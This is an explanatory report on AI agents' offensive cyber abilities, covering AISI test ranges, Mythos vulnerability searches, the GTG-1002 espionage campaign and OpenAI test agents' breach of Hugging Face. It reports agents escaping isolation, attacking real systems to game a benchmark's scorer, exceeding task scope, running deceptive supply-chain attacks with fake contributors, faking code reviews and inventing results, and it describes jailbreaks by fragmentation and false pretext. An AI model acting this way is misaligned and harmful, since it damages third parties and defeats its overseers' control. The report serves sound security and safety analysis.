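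Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban suspicious accounts, but it can't do this when people run their own copies. Safety training also gives little protection, since people who have the weights can often remove it. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few of AISI's shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

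AISI allowed each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. The models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In AISI's shorter tests, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and all six every time without that limit. A low score can therefore mean that the token limit was too low.

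A full run costs little compared with professional security work. At list prices, its 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Why a second try matters so much

In a long attack, small chances of failure add up. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing 32 steps is:

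0.95³² ≈ 19%

Now suppose the agent can try each step once more after a failure, and that the second try is independent of the first. It then fails at a step only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time:

(1 − 0.05²)³² ≈ 92%

With one retry per step, an attack that usually fails will usually succeed. A larger token budget allows more retries, which is probably one reason the agents got further when AISI let them use more tokens.

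An attacker can also repeat the whole attack, so a model that usually fails is still useful to someone who needs to get in only once. If three runs in ten succeed, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, the chance over ten runs would be about 65%.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But the steps in The Last Ones don't seem to be equally hard. If they were, a model that finished three runs in ten would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures came later in the attack than they would have with equally hard steps.

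Retries also don't help an agent that lacks a necessary skill. An agent that can do 31 of the 32 steps perfectly but can't do the other will never finish. Its average success rate per step is still about 97%, so the formula wrongly predicts that it will finish 36% of its runs, or 97% with one retry per step. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the records whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. A fresh run might help a model that lost track, but not one that lacks the skill. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.6, but would gain nothing if they all stopped at the same step.

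A real company would also change between attempts. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a company that discovers an intrusion will probably close the route the intruder used. But an attacker who kept the passwords from a failed run could start the next one further ahead. Retries could therefore help the attacker more or less than the formula suggests.

### What an agent adds to a scanner

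Attackers automated their work long before language models existed. A vulnerability scanner checks the programs on a network against a list of known flaws, and a password-guessing script tries likely passwords from a list. Both can retry all night, and each try costs far less than a call to a language model.

But a script can respond to a failure only in ways its programmer planned. If a server rejects a login with an unfamiliar message, the script records the failure and moves to the next item on its list. An agent can read the message, work out why the login failed and try something else. It can also use a password it found on another machine two hours earlier. Because an agent can use what it has learned so far, its retries within a run may help more than the independent retries in the formula.

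The advantage of an agent over a script is that nobody has to know the route through the network in advance. Someone who knew the route through The Last Ones could write a script for all 32 steps, and the script would probably be faster and more reliable than any agent, but it would be useless on a different network.

AI agents differ in a similar way from fuzzers, which are testing tools that feed a program millions of random or slightly altered files and watch for crashes. Modern fuzzers use feedback, keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they don't take into account what the code is meant to do. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, so heavily that they wrote papers about it, but they missed a flaw that had been there for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports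 that Mythos Preview found the flaw by reading the code.

### A thousand runs in search of a flaw

The FFmpeg flaw came from a larger search of open-source software by Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic. They put each program and its source code on an isolated machine, then asked an agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. To stop hundreds of agents from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each one a different file to start from. They assigned the files the model had rated most likely to contain a serious flaw first. Another agent then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

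Carlini and colleagues ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Searching FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

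Searches like this can be useful even with a very low success rate because software can check many of the results. A tool that detects memory errors can confirm whether a memory flaw reported by the model is real, so failed runs cost money but take little human time. In another test, Mythos Preview made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and took full control of ten fully patched programs. That success rate of about one in 700 would be poor for a person, but it is useful when the process can run unattended.

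Finding a flaw doesn't always lead to a working exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and the researchers think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to use at all. In a third program, which isolates customers' systems from one another in the cloud, Mythos Preview found a serious flaw but could not turn it into a working attack. But when it was given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed, it wrote 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts.

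Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders could not check most of these claims in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. But outside experts whom Anthropic paid to review 198 reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. A month later, Anthropic reported that companies using Mythos Preview on their own software had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare, one of those companies, considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

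None of this requires a new entry point, since the flaw in OpenBSD was part of its attack surface for 27 years. Agents make such flaws quicker and cheaper to find. The EchoLeak prompt injection looked valuable partly because comparable flaws in ordinary software were rare and expensive. If an agent can find those for a few thousand dollars, an attacker gains less from prompt injection, though nobody has shown that agents can find flaws comparable to EchoLeak so cheaply.

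Defenders can run the same search. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that defenders now have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. This comparison leaves out the time needed to fix the flaws. An attacker can use a flaw on the day an agent finds it, but a defender has to write a fix and get everyone to install it. In the longer run repairs favour defenders, because no attacker can use a fixed flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more eventually but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

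### What was missing from the simulation

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. Its designers had planted vulnerabilities that formed a route through the network, so a way through was certain to exist. The agent also started inside the network, whereas a real intruder first has to get in through phishing, an exposed flaw or perhaps prompt injection. The range had none of the usual security software and nobody watching for intruders, so the agent faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm on a defended network.

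The missing alarms matter most when an agent has to retry steps. Suppose every attempt at a step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would shut the intruder out. An agent that never failed a step would still finish only 19% of its attacks, by the same calculation as before. If it needed two tries at each step, it would finish about 4%.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones. AISI said it would build harder ranges, and it published results from one in December.

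### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it. The company's network has separate corporate, management and research sections and runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine and can block it. The designers did not deliberately leave attackers a route through the network. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

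AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

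Repeating whole runs made almost no difference here. A few more would not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were unnecessary for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence. Retries within a run did make a difference. AISI reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Nobody had planted known flaws in this network, so a scanner that looks for them would have found little.

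The test was still easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' abilities, since a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results. But the models might have done worse on the network AISI meant to build, where they would have had to get past the outer machines first.

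| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the network | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Security software | None | Automated protection on each machine |
| People responding to alerts | None | None |
| Agent's starting position | Inside the network | Further inside than intended |

Both networks were also small. Zero Energy had no real users, no forgotten old systems and no cloud services for managing logins, which most companies now use. Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack, while old systems and careless users make it easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' networks. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that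 the newest models could break into some British companies without human help. He also warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

Agents had mixed results against defences in other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on separate tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%, and failed to break into any fully hardened target. The consulting firm Booz Allen set several models against a defended Windows network with intrusion sensors, and only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored the models from the sensors' records, which is more reliable than trusting the models' own accounts, but the test doesn't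 show how they would fare against people who act on the alerts.

Irregular's evasion scores suggest that companies can still benefit a lot from monitoring their networks, if someone responds quickly. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took less than 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack like that could start when the security staff go home and finish before they return in the morning.

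## Two real intrusions carried out by AI agents

AISI's simulated companies had no customers to harm or security staff to notice an intruder. AI agents have also broken into real organisations. In 2025, a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 targets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, without being asked to.

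### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and spent ten days tracing it and banning the accounts behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

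The group had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

In one example, Claude scanned a target's systems, found a server-side request forgery flaw, wrote an exploit for it and checked that it would work. After an operator reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes. In another, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, copied the data and sorted it by intelligence value. That took two to six hours,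 and an operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to the summary published with Anthropic's report, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They chose the targets, decided when to move from scanning to attacking, and authorised the use of stolen credentials on further systems.

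The group mostly used free, widely available tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote its own code mainly to connect these tools to Claude. The attacks therefore used entry points the targets already had.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

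### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or include the technical traces that security companies often publish after an investigation, such as the internet addresses an attacker used. As a result, other companies can't search their own records for the same group, and outsiders can't check the attribution to China, in which Anthropic says it has high confidence. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed the successful intrusions, which matters because Claude's own records of success were unreliable.

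The estimate of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so if the operators did other work elsewhere, the figure is too high for the campaign as a whole. Even an accurate figure wouldn't establish autonomy, because a password-guessing script makes nearly all the guesses in an attack without being autonomous. The examples are better evidence of autonomy than the percentage, because in them Claude found a flaw and wrote an exploit for it.

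Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publishing it. It had first reported that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can easily reach it.

The company has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells AI and recommends that security teams use AI for defence. But it also disclosed that the group had fooled its model and that the model was unreliable, both of which reflect badly on its product. Later tests make the general account plausible. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any the group could have used, completed half the steps on average in AISI's undefended range without help, so the operators' decisions and checks were probably more important than their share of 10% to 20% suggests.

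### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The research model carried out most of the intrusion. Both models ran without the classifiers that block hacking in OpenAI's products.

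The agents got past the controls that should have kept them apart from one another and off the internet.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to examine what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent, acting as coordinator, sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work.

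OpenAI's account of the intrusion runs roughly as follows:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.
2. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software return private files, including credentials for its production systems.
3. Later that day, the agents exploited a second flaw, which made the software run part of a dataset's configuration as code.
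4. From the machines they had entered, the agents collected more credentials and used them to reach others.

Within 13 hours of entering the first machine, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The reconstruction includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

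The agents did less damage than this access allowed. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests. They also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private projects and got its build pipeline to run a command. The change never reached a release, so users received nothing like the malicious Nx packages.

### The weaknesses at Hugging Face

The second flaw was a template injection. A template is text with slots that software fills in, and the attacker adds an expression that the software evaluates as code. This flaw belongs to the same family as SQL injection. Developers can prevent it by never evaluating expressions from untrusted sources, or by evaluating them only in an environment that limits what the expressions can do. The first flaw was also ordinary: the software opened private files named in a file from outside. Hugging Face's first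 account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said that both flaws had run code. In its later reconstruction, Hugging Face agrees with OpenAI that the first flaw only disclosed files.

Much of the agents' remaining access came from credentials. Users had left some working credentials in public, and the machines that processed strangers' datasets held others that gave access to further systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the usual remedies, including short-lived credentials and fewer privileges, and describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. This is fair to the weaknesses but slightly understates what the agents did, since they had to find the flaws in Hugging Face's software and work out how to combine them.

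The agents spread through the network over a weekend, which also helped them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers.

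METR's explanation is probably better, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from commands. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The agents could have had both motives, and some did download private files from another security benchmark.

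Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's later report describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which makes it hard to accept Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have regarded what they did as cheating. The agents may not have wanted to harm Hugging Face, but they still broke in when it seemed useful for a test score.

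### Directed and undirected attacks

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Human operators | The agents |
| Purpose | Espionage | A better test score |
| Work in parallel | About 30 targets | About 700 agents against one target |
| Human approval | At several points in each campaign | None |
| Who detected the attack | Anthropic, from the use of its model | Hugging Face, from activity on its own systems |

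GTG-1002 reached more targets by attacking them in parallel. Its framework kept a separate record for each target, so a failure at one company did not delay the attack on another. If "a handful" of successful intrusions means five, the group got into about one target in six, which may be enough for espionage against many targets.

At Hugging Face, the agents concentrated on one target and shared what they learned. Agents in separate tests repeated the trick with the malicious dataset, and at least one used a production credential that another had posted on the message board. Sharing can help far more than independent retries. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one agent makes all three is about 0.07%. If they share their findings, a different agent can make each discovery, and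 the chance of getting all three is about 99.7%. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which real ones are not.

Human operators slowed GTG-1002 down at each decision, but they could also throw out Claude's false claims. The agents at Hugging Face had no human supervisor to do this. However, a false claim about a stolen password is easy to check by trying the password, and because hundreds of agents were using one another's results, some mistakes would have come to light in the same way.

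Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group used a model that ran on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's report doesn't mention any victim noticing the intrusion first. Hugging Face detected its own intruder with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

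OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but said the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as missed warnings. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

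### What would have stopped them

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop GTG-1002, because the group gave the model only fragments of the attack and a false explanation of their purpose. Banning the accounts ended the group's use of Claude, but a ban would be less effective today because such a group could run an open model like Kimi K3. The targets could have protected themselves by fixing the flaws the group exploited and limiting what each stolen credential could access, but Anthropic doesn't say whether fixes were available.

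Hugging Face's repairs are better documented. It closed both routes through the dataset software, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its machines. Of these, limits on credentials and privileges would probably have helped most. Closing one flaw blocks only one route, and 700 agents might have found another. If a machine that processes strangers' files holds no useful credentials, an attacker who takes it over will find it harder to reach other systems.

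OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face attack at any time by switching off the agents, had its staff understood what the agents were doing. That remedy is missing when the attacker is a spy agency. Some of the usual deterrents were irrelevant, because the agents had no fear of arrest and the people responsible for them didn't know there was an attack to call off. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and asks why OpenAI doesn't face charges under the US computer-crime law.

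### The part played by prompt injection

None of these accounts describes prompt injection as a way into either set of targets. GTG-1002's operators did manipulate a language model, but they did so as users of their own agent, which makes it a jailbreak rather than prompt injection. The targets would have faced the same scans and exploits if the group had used a model without safeguards.

At Hugging Face, the word "injection" appears in the reports because of the template flaw, which involves no language model.

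The message board is a harder case. Agents took on work because of notes their users had not written, which resembles indirect prompt injection. METR doesn't describe it that way, and no outsider was giving orders. Most of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat and found others with the same aim. Still, an agent that accepts assignments from an unknown author might accept them from an attacker who could write to the same board.

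In another case, agents used prompt injection themselves. In July 2026 AISI gave models internet access for a cyber test, and according to its *Incident Report*, the models took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 documented actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison describes an example in which an agent proposed a change containing a hidden prompt injection to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

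### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published a test of whether models would make this kind of attack without being asked. AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, so no real project was at risk, and switched off the classifiers meant to block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

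According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra then looked for another route, writing malicious code for a piece of third-party software and inventing contributors to submit it. The fake contributors first made harmless contributions to win the reviewer's trust, while other fake accounts posted support. Some of the comments argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem. The method resembles the axios attack, in which a person rather than a model deceived the maintainer.

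Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

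The test shows that the model could carry out a long attack involving deception and that, under these conditions, it sometimes chose to. The 29.2% rate can't be assumed to apply to Astra's ordinary use, because most users don't give it a hacking task whose obvious solutions have already failed, and the released product has safeguards that AISI turned off. AISI says those safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but this test didn't measure how often they succeed.

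AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it thinks no one can get hurt, or hold back if it suspects a safety test. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July incidents, in which other models attacked real systems during tests, make that more plausible. Help Net Security also reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

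By contrast, OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules across its alignment tests as a whole. Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules across many tasks and still be more willing, or more able, to complete one kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

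Astra went beyond its task without any injected instruction, so companies that use such a model have reason to restrict an agent even when everything it reads is trustworthy. AISI suggests that isolation and monitoring may be necessary in addition to OpenAI's safeguards, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.
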